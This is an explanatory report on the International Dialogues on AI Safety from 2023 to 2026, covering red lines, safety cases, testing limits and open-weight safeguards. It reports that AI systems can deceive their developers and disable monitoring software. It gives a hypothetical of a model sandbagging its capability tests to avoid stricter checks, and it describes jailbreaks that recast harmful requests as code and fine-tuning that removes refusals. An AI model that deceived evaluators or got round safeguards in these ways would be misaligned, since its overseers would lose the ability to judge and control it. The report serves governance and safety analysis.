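# Chinese scientists and developer safety assurance in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

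## The scientists, the dialogues and the Beijing statement of March 2024

In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West meet to discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and sign joint statements about them. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed. From the start, the signatories have asked for safety assurance, the field's term for the evidence and argument a developer uses to show others that a model is acceptably safe, before and after release.

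FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, organised the first meeting jointly with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project and takes no money from corporate AI labs, has co-hosted the later meetings with local partners.

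The statements are not binding and no government is a party to them, so any influence they have comes from the people who sign them. Staff of Chinese AI companies signed the Beijing statement, but AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, pointed out at the time that their signatures did not commit the companies to any concrete safety measure.

### Yao, Zhang and Xue

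Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. According to *知彼知己* (陳, 2026), a profile in the Taiwanese press, he received the award in 2000, gave up a tenured post at Princeton in 2004 to work full time at Tsinghua, and became the first dean of Tsinghua's College of AI in 2024. He is also dean of the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Graduates of his course at Tsinghua have founded many of China's top technology companies, Tobin reported in the New York Times. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Yao as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risk. He has voiced this concern in China as well as abroad, saying at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

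Zhang was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company that also develops AI models, and later became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He has also served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, the review of scientific evidence that Bengio leads.

Xue Lan, the policy scholar of the three, did not help found the dialogues. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms include a call to keep AI always under human control. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and sat on the expert planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international document on research priorities in AI safety. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars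 Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that he spoke about existential risk at a public meeting there in April 2026.

These are influential people, but none of the posts they hold now gives them power over an AI developer. Their signing records also differ.

| Meeting | Yao | Zhang | Xue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | signed | signed | not on the list |
| Beijing, March 2024 | signed | signed | signed |
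| Venice, September 2024 | signed | attended; records conflict | signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | signed | signed | signed |
| London, April 2026 | signed | signed | unclear |

The full Oxford list, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), includes Yao and Zhang but not Xue. Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists Zhang among the scientists who met in Venice. A stored copy of the Venice signatory list omits his name, but another IDAIS roster lists him as a signatory. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang as signers. It does not mention Xue, but that omission does not establish whether Xue signed.

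### Models and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Some developers keep such a model on their own computers and let customers send it requests, so the developers can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it. Others publish the trained parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, as this kind is called, after releasing it. Most of China's frontier developers release open-weight models, which affects nearly everything the IDAIS signatories ask for.

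A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability or tends to behave dangerously. Testers might check whether it can advise a user on making dangerous chemicals or make a cyberattack easier for a novice. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail or cause harm. In the month of the Beijing meeting, for example, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions rewrote harmful requests as computer code and sent them to eight language models. AI Safety in China reported that the rewritten requests got past every model's safety guardrails more than 80% of the time.

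A developer that has run such tests can keep the results to itself, show them to an authority, or publish them. Demanding that it show them to an authority is different from demanding that it publish them.

### The Oxford statement of 2023

The founders and about twenty other experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. Only some of them signed the resulting statement, which was dated 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit began.

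The statement's signatories wanted anyone who creates, sells or uses a sufficiently capable model to have to register, and they extended this rule to "open-source copies and derivatives" (IDAIS, 2023). Taken literally, this would require a company that downloaded and adapted a powerful open-weight model to register, and might require the same of a hobbyist. The signatories also wanted independent third parties to audit frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would have to share comprehensive risk assessments, risk-management policies and predictions of their systems' behaviour with the relevant authorities, but the statement did not require them to publish anything.

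The signatories also called for clear red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have, but they did not list any. Under their proposal, a system that crossed a red line would be terminated immediately, "including all copies". It is hard to see how anyone could do this to an open-weight model, because other people have copies on their own computers.

For the most advanced models, developers were to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross the lines. Under the firmer Chinese text, which Tsinghua University published alongside the English, developers *must* prove this to regulators to obtain their approval. An English reader could take the sentence as advice about good conduct, while a Chinese reader would more likely see a licensing scheme.

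### Five red lines

Twenty-four people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) after the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. They supplied the list that the Oxford signatories had left out, and called it non-exhaustive:

1. No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve the step and help to carry it out. The line covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
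2. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

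In a discussion of red lines that refers to the Beijing statement, the World Economic Forum (2025) separates harmful uses of AI by humans from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The Beijing statement's red lines cover both. The one on weapons mainly concerns what a person could do with a model's help, and the others concern what a system does or could do by itself.

Another difference in the wording matters more for testing. The lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a model crosses them by having the ability, even if it never uses it. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does. A tester can look for an ability by asking the model to perform the task, but has to predict how the model will behave in situations that have not yet arisen to rule out an action.

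The red lines also do not define when an AI system gains power "unduly" or when help with a weapon becomes "substantial". The signatories knew this, and asked for methods to turn the lines into workable tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended and signed, found "remarkable agreement" on the lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). Agreement is easier to reach while the thresholds are undefined, and among people who chose to attend a meeting on the subject.

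The first governance proposal is that governments should immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). Registering training runs would let a government know about a model before it exists. Registration was meant to give governments sight of the most advanced AI within their borders, and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The signatories gave no figure for the thresholds. They also left out the Oxford phrase about open-source copies and derivatives, although governments can do little to stem a model's distribution once its developer has published the weights.

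The signatories proposed market access as the means of enforcement between countries. Regulators in each country would adopt globally aligned requirements. Unlike the Oxford audits, which examined developers and their models, an international audit would then check whether a country's regulations met the global standard. Access to global markets would depend on the result, so a country with lax rules would have a reason to tighten them to protect its companies' exports. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, but did not say who would run the audit or why a large country would submit to it.

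The last major demand was that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, a figure carried over from Oxford. At least two signers individually supported a smaller minimum. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, proposed at least 10 or 15% at a roundtable that month. Zhang Ya-Qin had also publicly called for a minimum share, and AI Safety in China noted that both men's proposals were below the third they had signed for.

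### The onus on developers

In the statement's section on measurement, IDAIS put the onus on developers "to convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines. Developers could do this through rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a new model could help someone design a pathogen. If the developer may release any model in which the regulator has not found a fault, the regulator has to obtain access, design and pay for the tests, and finish them before the launch date. If it finds nothing or runs out of time, the developer can release the model. The developer knows far more about the model, but has little reason to look hard for a danger that could only count against it. If the burden is on the developer instead, it has a reason to investigate, because it can't release the model until it has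 answered the regulator's question. Medicines are regulated roughly this way. The manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

Under this arrangement, the regulator still needs the expertise to tell a good argument from a bad one, but criticising a developer's argument is easier than searching for every danger from scratch.

Empirical evaluations are the most available evidence for a developer's safety argument, but they can't easily show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. One success at a dangerous task is enough to show that the model has the ability, while even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly.

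A quantitative guarantee puts a number on the remaining risk. The simplest version uses ordinary statistics. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each request, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so after 3,000 trials without misbehaviour, a developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the model handles ten million such requests a day, that bound still allows up to 10,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but attackers deliberately choose requests that break this assumption.

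A mathematical proof would remove the sampling problem, since it covers every case that fits its premises. But it would first need an exact definition of what it rules out, and nobody has a formal definition of unduly increasing one's influence. Yao, who helped put modern cryptography on its mathematical foundations, knows such proofs better than most. In July 2025 he said that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). If he is right, proof was something for researchers to work towards, and developers in 2024 had to rely on evaluations and perhaps some numerical bounds.

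The possibility of deception, which one of the red lines covers, weakens even that evidence. A model that could consistently mislead its designers about its abilities could also pass their evaluations, so clean results would prove little. A developer therefore has to deal with deception before its tests for the other four red lines can convince anyone.

The Beijing signatories placed the burden of demonstrating safety on the developer. They did not say whom the developer must convince (at Oxford it had been the regulator), how much evidence is enough, what happens to a developer who falls short, or whether anyone outside would see the results. Russell had been blunter in the Oxford press release, where he said of developers unable to demonstrate safety that "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Later meetings developed the Beijing principle partly through the safety case,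 a structured argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

### The second day in Beijing

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, read the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement" of the forum and its outcomes.

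It seems safe to conclude that the Chinese government was content for prominent Chinese scientists to discuss loss of control over AI with foreigners and to sign a text about it. Senior officials attended, probably deliberately, and the co-host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has government backing.

It is less clear that officials endorsed the outcomes. The organisers, who had every reason to be pleased, reported the enthusiasm without naming any official or ministry or saying which part of the statement the officials liked. By their account, the discussion centred on the need for international cooperation, which a government can welcome without wanting its own companies to prove anything before a release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required providers to carry out safety evaluations, but Singer and colleagues describe these as focused mainly on preventing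 politically sensitive content. An official who favoured testing by developers could have had that kind in mind.

Officials' next actions fit the cautious reading better. On 24 March Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum, and AI Safety in China found no new official position in the speech. In July the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". This gave AI safety a higher priority, but no evidence links it to the Beijing meeting. The decision did not specify the risks, and the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations.

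## What developers were asked to prove, Venice 2024 and Shanghai 2025

The Beijing signatories had left open whom a developer must convince, and with what evidence. The scientists took up both questions in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, at a meeting about enforcing the red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), says frontier developers must demonstrate to "domestic authorities", meaning their own country's regulators, that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. Because this covers systems under development, a company would have to do so even for a model it never released.

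The signatories called their rules for doing this the Safety Assurance Framework, which works in steps.

### One model's path through the Venice framework

The framework sorts models by what they can do. An early-warning threshold is a level of capability, set below a red line, that triggers stricter checks. Some developers already had something similar in their responsible scaling policies, voluntary promises to add safeguards as their models become more capable. The Venice signatories wanted to harmonise these policies but proposed no thresholds of their own.

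A threshold should sit far enough below the red line to allow for errors in testing and for gains a model makes between tests. Suppose, for illustration, that testers score models from 0 to 100 on their ability to help with a biological weapon, and that experts put the red line at 60. If testers may underestimate a model by up to 10 points, and a model can gain 5 points between rounds of testing, the threshold can be no higher than 45. If it were 55, a model that scored 54 might already be over the red line while its developer was still doing only the lighter checks.

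Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, and the first version scores 30, which is below the threshold. Models below the threshold need "only limited testing and evaluation", so the company runs its tests and puts Heron on sale. It has to repeat the tests regularly because the next version may be more capable.

The next version scores 50. The company now has to submit a high-confidence safety case before release, because good test results are no longer enough. The main claim in that case might be that selling access to Heron through the company's own servers will not substantially help anyone make a biological weapon. Narrower claims would support this one: Heron refuses nearly all such requests, a separate filter blocks most of the answers that slip through, and staff ban users who keep trying. Each claim needs its own evidence. For sufficiently advanced systems, the signatories also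 wanted the safety case to cover the company's incentives and lines of accountability. It would matter, for example, if the manager who could stop Heron's launch earned a bonus for launching on time.

Independent auditors check the company's claims before release, with access to its staff, systems and records. They could find in the records that the company ran twenty tests and reported only the twelve that went well. An engineer could tell them which result had worried the team. The signatories tied these audits to regular testing in general, so on a literal reading the first version of Heron would have needed an audit too.

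A government could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains Heron further or releases it. Requiring approval before further training matters because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, or the company could use it internally. But the wording is weaker for expert approval, which states "could" require, than for testing and audits, which they "should" mandate. A country could therefore follow every firm recommendation in the framework without giving anyone the power to reject a safety case. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that developers *must* demonstrate safety to the authorities, because a demonstration means little if the authorities have to accept a bad one.

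After release, the company and the authorities monitor Heron. The signatories suggested continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour, central databases of AI incidents, and reports on where critical systems use AI, because they expected advanced models to interact increasingly with users and with each other in ways that testers can't foresee. They also proposed automated checks that a safety case's assumptions still hold. If Heron's safety case assumed that people only chat with it, and a customer connects it to laboratory robots, the safety case no longer covers that use, and the check should shut Heron down safely. This works because Heron runs on the company's servers. If the company had published the weights, the customer could delete the check.

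The idea of checking a model while it runs has lasted. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes Yao, Xue and Zhang, includes "validated deployment" and "runtime assurance" among its principles.

### Who would see the evidence

The company tests Heron and shows its evidence to auditors, authorities and perhaps independent experts. The Venice signatories did not require it to publish anything, and they used "transparency" to mean the access that auditors get. They did want a safety case that "would convince the scientific community", and scientists are hard to convince if they can't read the argument. Still, a regulator could meet that requirement by showing the safety case to a few scientists in confidence.

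They also proposed research on privacy-preserving methods that would let a state confirm a developer's test results and check that the safeguards described in a safety case are in place. Later, the same methods might let one state check another's claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on this.

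The official Chinese translation of the statement might give companies a different idea of what to submit than the English does. In the translation, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), "safety case" becomes a "highly credible argument" in one place, a literal "safety case" in another, and a "safety report" everywhere else. A company could write a safety report by listing its test scores, but a safety case also has to explain why those scores show the model is safe enough to release. The Chinese summary of the framework also omits the words "prior to deploying", although the later passage on expert approval mentions deployment.

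### Why passing tests is not enough

The Venice signatories accepted that tests can warn of danger, but wrote that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. For example, suppose Heron refuses all 1,000 independent dangerous requests in a test. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which still allows about 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. Testers would need about 30 million requests without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10 million.

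Whether 30,000 failures matter depends on the kind of failure. Heron giving 30,000 rude answers would embarrass the company, but giving even one person a working recipe for a pathogen could be catastrophic. The red lines concern catastrophic harms, for which ordinary testing would have to be implausibly thorough.

The calculation also overstates how much the tests show. If the testers wrote 50 dangerous questions and reworded each one twenty times, and rewording rarely changes the outcome, the evidence is closer to that from 50 tests than from 1,000. The upper bound is then about 6%. Real requests may also differ from the test questions, and a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use if it can detect that it is being tested.

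The signatories also wanted to know things that companies often do not test. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, industry tests often look for dangerous capabilities that developers hope not to find, rather than verifying that a model is safe or reliable. Access to records would help the auditors judge whether a company that found nothing had searched properly.

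### Shanghai and the evidence of deception

The fourth meeting, on 22–25 July 2025, focused on AI deception and on systems escaping human control. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The resulting Shanghai Consensus stated that some current AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts" (IDAIS). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says that earlier statements had described such risks as largely in the future, and Concordia AI saw a heightened sense of urgency in the change. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the consensus.

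In support, the signatories presented several examples and case studies of this behaviour. A single case can show that a model is capable of something, such as disabling the software that monitors it. A handful of cases is much weaker evidence of "propensity", or what models tend to do, because a researcher may have tried hundreds of situations before finding one in which the model misbehaved. The case studies therefore support the signatories' claim about "some" systems better than they would support any estimate of how often ordinary users meet the problem.

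Even rare deception would damage the first step of the Venice framework, which uses test scores to decide which models get strict checks. If Heron's second version could deliberately score 40 instead of 50, the company would never have to write a safety case. The auditors might not notice, since the company's records would accurately show a score of 40.

The signatories asked frontier developers for safety assurance. They also called for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and share information about risks, and for investment in systems designed to be safe from the beginning.

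Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives the fullest summary of the request to developers. Before deploying a model, they should carry out thorough internal checks, obtain third-party assessments, and run in-depth simulated attacks and red-teaming. If the model reaches a critical capability threshold, such as the ability to help non-experts create biochemical weapons, they should disclose the potential risks to "governments or relevant authorities". IDAIS's own summary adds monitoring before and after deployment.

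| | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025, in the summaries by IDAIS and Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the developer | regular tests for dangerous capabilities | internal checks, simulated attacks and red-teaming |
| Outside check | audit with access to staff, systems and records | third-party assessment |
| Duty above a capability threshold | high-confidence safety case | disclosure of potential risks to authorities |
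| Expert approval | states could require it | no mention |
| Monitoring | after release | before and after release |
| Disclosure to the public | no requirement | no mention |

The Shanghai signatories clearly kept the Venice requests for testing, outside checks and monitoring, and they made red-teaming an explicit request. It is unclear whether they also wanted public disclosure, or whether they dropped safety cases and expert approval, because the summaries are only a few sentences long and could easily have left these points out.

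The duty that Geopolitechs describes is still weaker than the one in Venice. A developer could tell the authorities that its new model can help novices make biochemical weapons, then release it without showing that the risk was acceptable. The example is also an odd threshold for an early warning, because a model with that ability has probably already crossed the Beijing red line on weapons of mass destruction.

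The Shanghai signatories included people close to Chinese developers. Zhu Yibo co-founded the AI company Stepfun, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying hold posts in the industry alliance behind the Chinese safety commitments. Afterwards the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Zhang had said after Venice that many governments, "including China", referred to the IDAIS statements when writing policy and regulations. He was well placed to know, but he named no particular rule in FAR.AI's account, and as a founder of the dialogues he had an interest in presenting them as influential.

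### Yao on missing guarantees

On 26 July, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, Yao explained at the World AI Conference why he thought AI safety mattered more as powerful systems approached. In Jin's paraphrase, he said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A news flash, *Yao Qizhi* (2025), reports the remark slightly differently, making it clearer that the missing guarantee concerns AI's *security*.

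Merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list, shows what Yao had in mind. It splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. A computer scientist can prove that it puts every possible list in order using at most about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons for *n* items, or about 20 million comparisons for a million items. The proof covers lists that nobody has tried, so computer scientists don't have to test many lists and hope that the method works on the next one.

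Developers of large AI models write the training procedure, but it produces billions of parameters, and they have no theorem for predicting how the resulting model will respond to an unfamiliar request. A safety case for such a model therefore has to rely on test results and on the safeguards around the model.

The lack of a formal proof doesn't by itself make assurance hopeless. Engineers build bridges without the kind of proof that computer scientists have for merge sort. They rely on well-tested physics, which lets them calculate from the measured strength of steel how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried. AI developers lack a theory that would let them use test results to predict how a model will respond to requests they haven't tested.

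The Shanghai request for systems that are safe by design can be read as an attempt to get one. Yao said that people everywhere could enjoy better lives if governments and others implemented safety governance well. Jin (2025) reported in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* that Russell, in another interview at the conference, wanted developers to put safety ahead of competing to build ever more advanced black-box systems.

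### Can anyone write the safety case?

The Venice signatories defined a high-confidence safety case as a "quantitative analysis" that would convince scientists. A developer might object that nobody can write one for a frontier model, and the signatories nearly conceded this when they wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the Venice statement, has said that there is neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. He was talking about systems far beyond human ability, though, and the Venice thresholds would apply well before AI reached that level.

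Suppose that 100 people a year seriously try to get Heron's help in making a pathogen. The company estimates that one in 100 gets past the refusals and filters, and that its staff miss one in ten of those. That gives 100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. But this assumes that people who get past the filters are no better than anyone else at avoiding the staff. If everyone who gets past the filters can also fool the staff, there would be one success a year. The company has little evidence about which assumption is right, and even less about whether 100 people or 5,000 will try.

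The definition may have been chosen late. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed a different wording, apparently from an earlier draft, in which developers would show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". That wording still requires some estimate of probability, but it leaves more room for expert judgement and doesn't make the scientific community the judge. It also includes "transparent", which the final definition lacks.

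Supporters of the Venice standard can reply that developers should not release a model that nobody can show to be safe. This follows from putting the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators of medicines do. The signatories also wanted states eventually to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, so refusing some models is consistent with their aims.

The reply is convincing for models that could help to kill very large numbers of people. But if no developer can meet the standard, the framework in effect bans every model above the threshold, so its reach depends heavily on where the experts set that threshold. The signatories named neither a threshold nor an acceptable level of risk. A standard that nobody can meet honestly also tempts companies to supply confident numbers with little evidence, and a regulator under commercial pressure may be glad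 to accept them.

The objection is weaker against a limited release. If the company offers Heron to a few vetted hospitals that make 10,000 requests in total, the same 0.3% bound allows about 30 failures instead of 30,000, and the people making the requests have much less reason to want a pathogen. The company could defend that release with evidence it can collect, and widen access as the evidence improves. It couldn't do this with an open-weight model, because it couldn't limit who used the model.

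## The London statement of April 2026 and open-weight releases

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, hosted by the Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The statement is almost entirely about people using AI to attack other people, whereas the Shanghai signatories had worried mainly about AI systems deceiving their makers and escaping control. The London statement mentions loss of control once, in the last paragraph, among the risks still ahead.

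The Venice statement had already raised misuse, pairing "loss of human control" with "malicious use" in a line quoted by Futurism, but events had since made the subject more pressing. According to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Eight days later, in *AI cyber threats*, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

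The new emphasis changes what testers have to look for. Unlike a model that escapes control, a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital may be doing exactly what its user asked, so it could pass every test for deception and still be too dangerous to publish.

The signatories wrote about "non-state actors", such as criminal groups and lone individuals, which also makes agreement between rival governments easier because neither Washington nor Beijing is accused. They gave both governments a particular responsibility for coordination. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

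### The forecast for the following year

The signatories predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (by about April 2027). They thought some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage.

This is a forecast about access, so it could come true even if no attack succeeds. It is also hard to check because the signatories did not say which capabilities they meant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn* reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in August. These companies know the technology well, but many also sell the AI tools they want defenders to use.

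The signatories gave no date for biology. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The evidence on novices doing actual laboratory work was more limited. As of mid-2025, AI could help them with "some steps".

The figures at the end of the statement deserve less weight, because they differ between the English and Chinese versions and the signatories showed no calculation for either. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which is about a tenth of the money and ten times the lives.

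### What developers would have to do

Governments and developers would jointly set capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model that reached one would be tested before deployment, and its developer would delay wider release where warranted. The signatories wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to establish these rules, though they did not say whether that meant a treaty, national laws or contracts.

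Developers would use the delay to give vetted defenders early access. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the Venice example, can find 600 serious flaws in hospital software, and its maintainers can fix 15 a day. An attacker who gets Heron after 30 days can still use 150 of the flaws, but after 40 days the maintainers have fixed them all. This is why the signatories could say that delays are not necessarily permanent. Once Heron is on sale, its developer would check users' identities and monitor their requests for misuse.

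Delay helps less in biology, because defences such as better air filtration, antivirals and screening of DNA orders could take years rather than 40 days to put in place. The signatories therefore wanted to limit access to the most dangerous biological capabilities to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, until those defences mature. They also proposed tiers of oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous models, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

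Early access is in one way a stronger check than the Venice signatories' safety case, because an authority that has the model can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's argument and choice of tests. But the London signatories did not repeat the demand that developers prove their models safe, and the terms "safety case" and "red line" do not appear in the statement. If the authority tests a model and finds no problems, the developer seems free to release it. The Beijing signatories meant to remove this weakness by putting the burden of proof on developers. The London signatories also did not ask anyone to publish test results.

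### What stops working once the weights are public

A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), adds that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that people can use the models where nobody monitors them. Most of the measures in the London statement depend on the developer hosting the model.

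| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer can turn a user away | Anyone with a copy can use it |
| Misuse monitoring | The developer can see requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Separate filter on answers | It blocks some dangerous answers | The user can leave it out |
| Training the model to refuse | The user has to trick the model | The user can also train the refusals away |
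| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Filtering the training data | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | It still lacks it until someone supplies it |

In the earlier estimate for Heron, 100 people a year wanted help with a pathogen, and refusals, filters and staff reduced the number of successes to 0.1 a year. If the company publishes the weights, a determined user can remove the refusals and filters, and the staff can't ban anyone. Up to 100 people a year then get whatever help Heron is able to give, and the company can influence only how much that is.

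A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to test both the version it plans to publish and what an attacker could turn that version into, with the refusals trained away and search tools attached. It also has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet, because it can't withdraw the model once they appear.

### Filtering the training data

The London signatories called data filtering one of the few potential safeguards for open-weight releases. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the knowledge, and an attacker only has to extract it.

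In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. In a weaker version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

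The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them further on text about biological threats. Users can typically undo older safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

This is the best evidence for the London recommendation, but it comes from small models that had little knowledge to begin with. The researchers trained only until their models scored 50% on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would give 25%. The questions covered harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so a rich attacker could afford to train for longer if it could find enough relevant text. The London signatories wanted governments to help secure the most worrying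 pathogen datasets, which would make that text harder to find.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. These results help explain why the signatories called filtering "not a durable standalone solution" and hoped only that it would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers develop something stronger.

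The signatories recommended filtering only for biology. Filtering would probably work badly for cyberattacks, because most of the knowledge needed to break into a program is also needed to write and repair one, and a model without it would be bad at programming. So for cyberattacks, which the signatories considered the most urgent threat, the only measures they linked specifically to open weights were testing and delay before release.

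### Conditions on openness

The London signatories' biological proposals would rule out some open-weight releases, although the signatories did not ask for a ban on open-weight models. A developer can't choose who downloads its weights, so if only validated users may have a dangerous capability, it can publish the weights only of models that lack that capability. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly argues in *Beyond the binary* that developers should open models only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks effectively.

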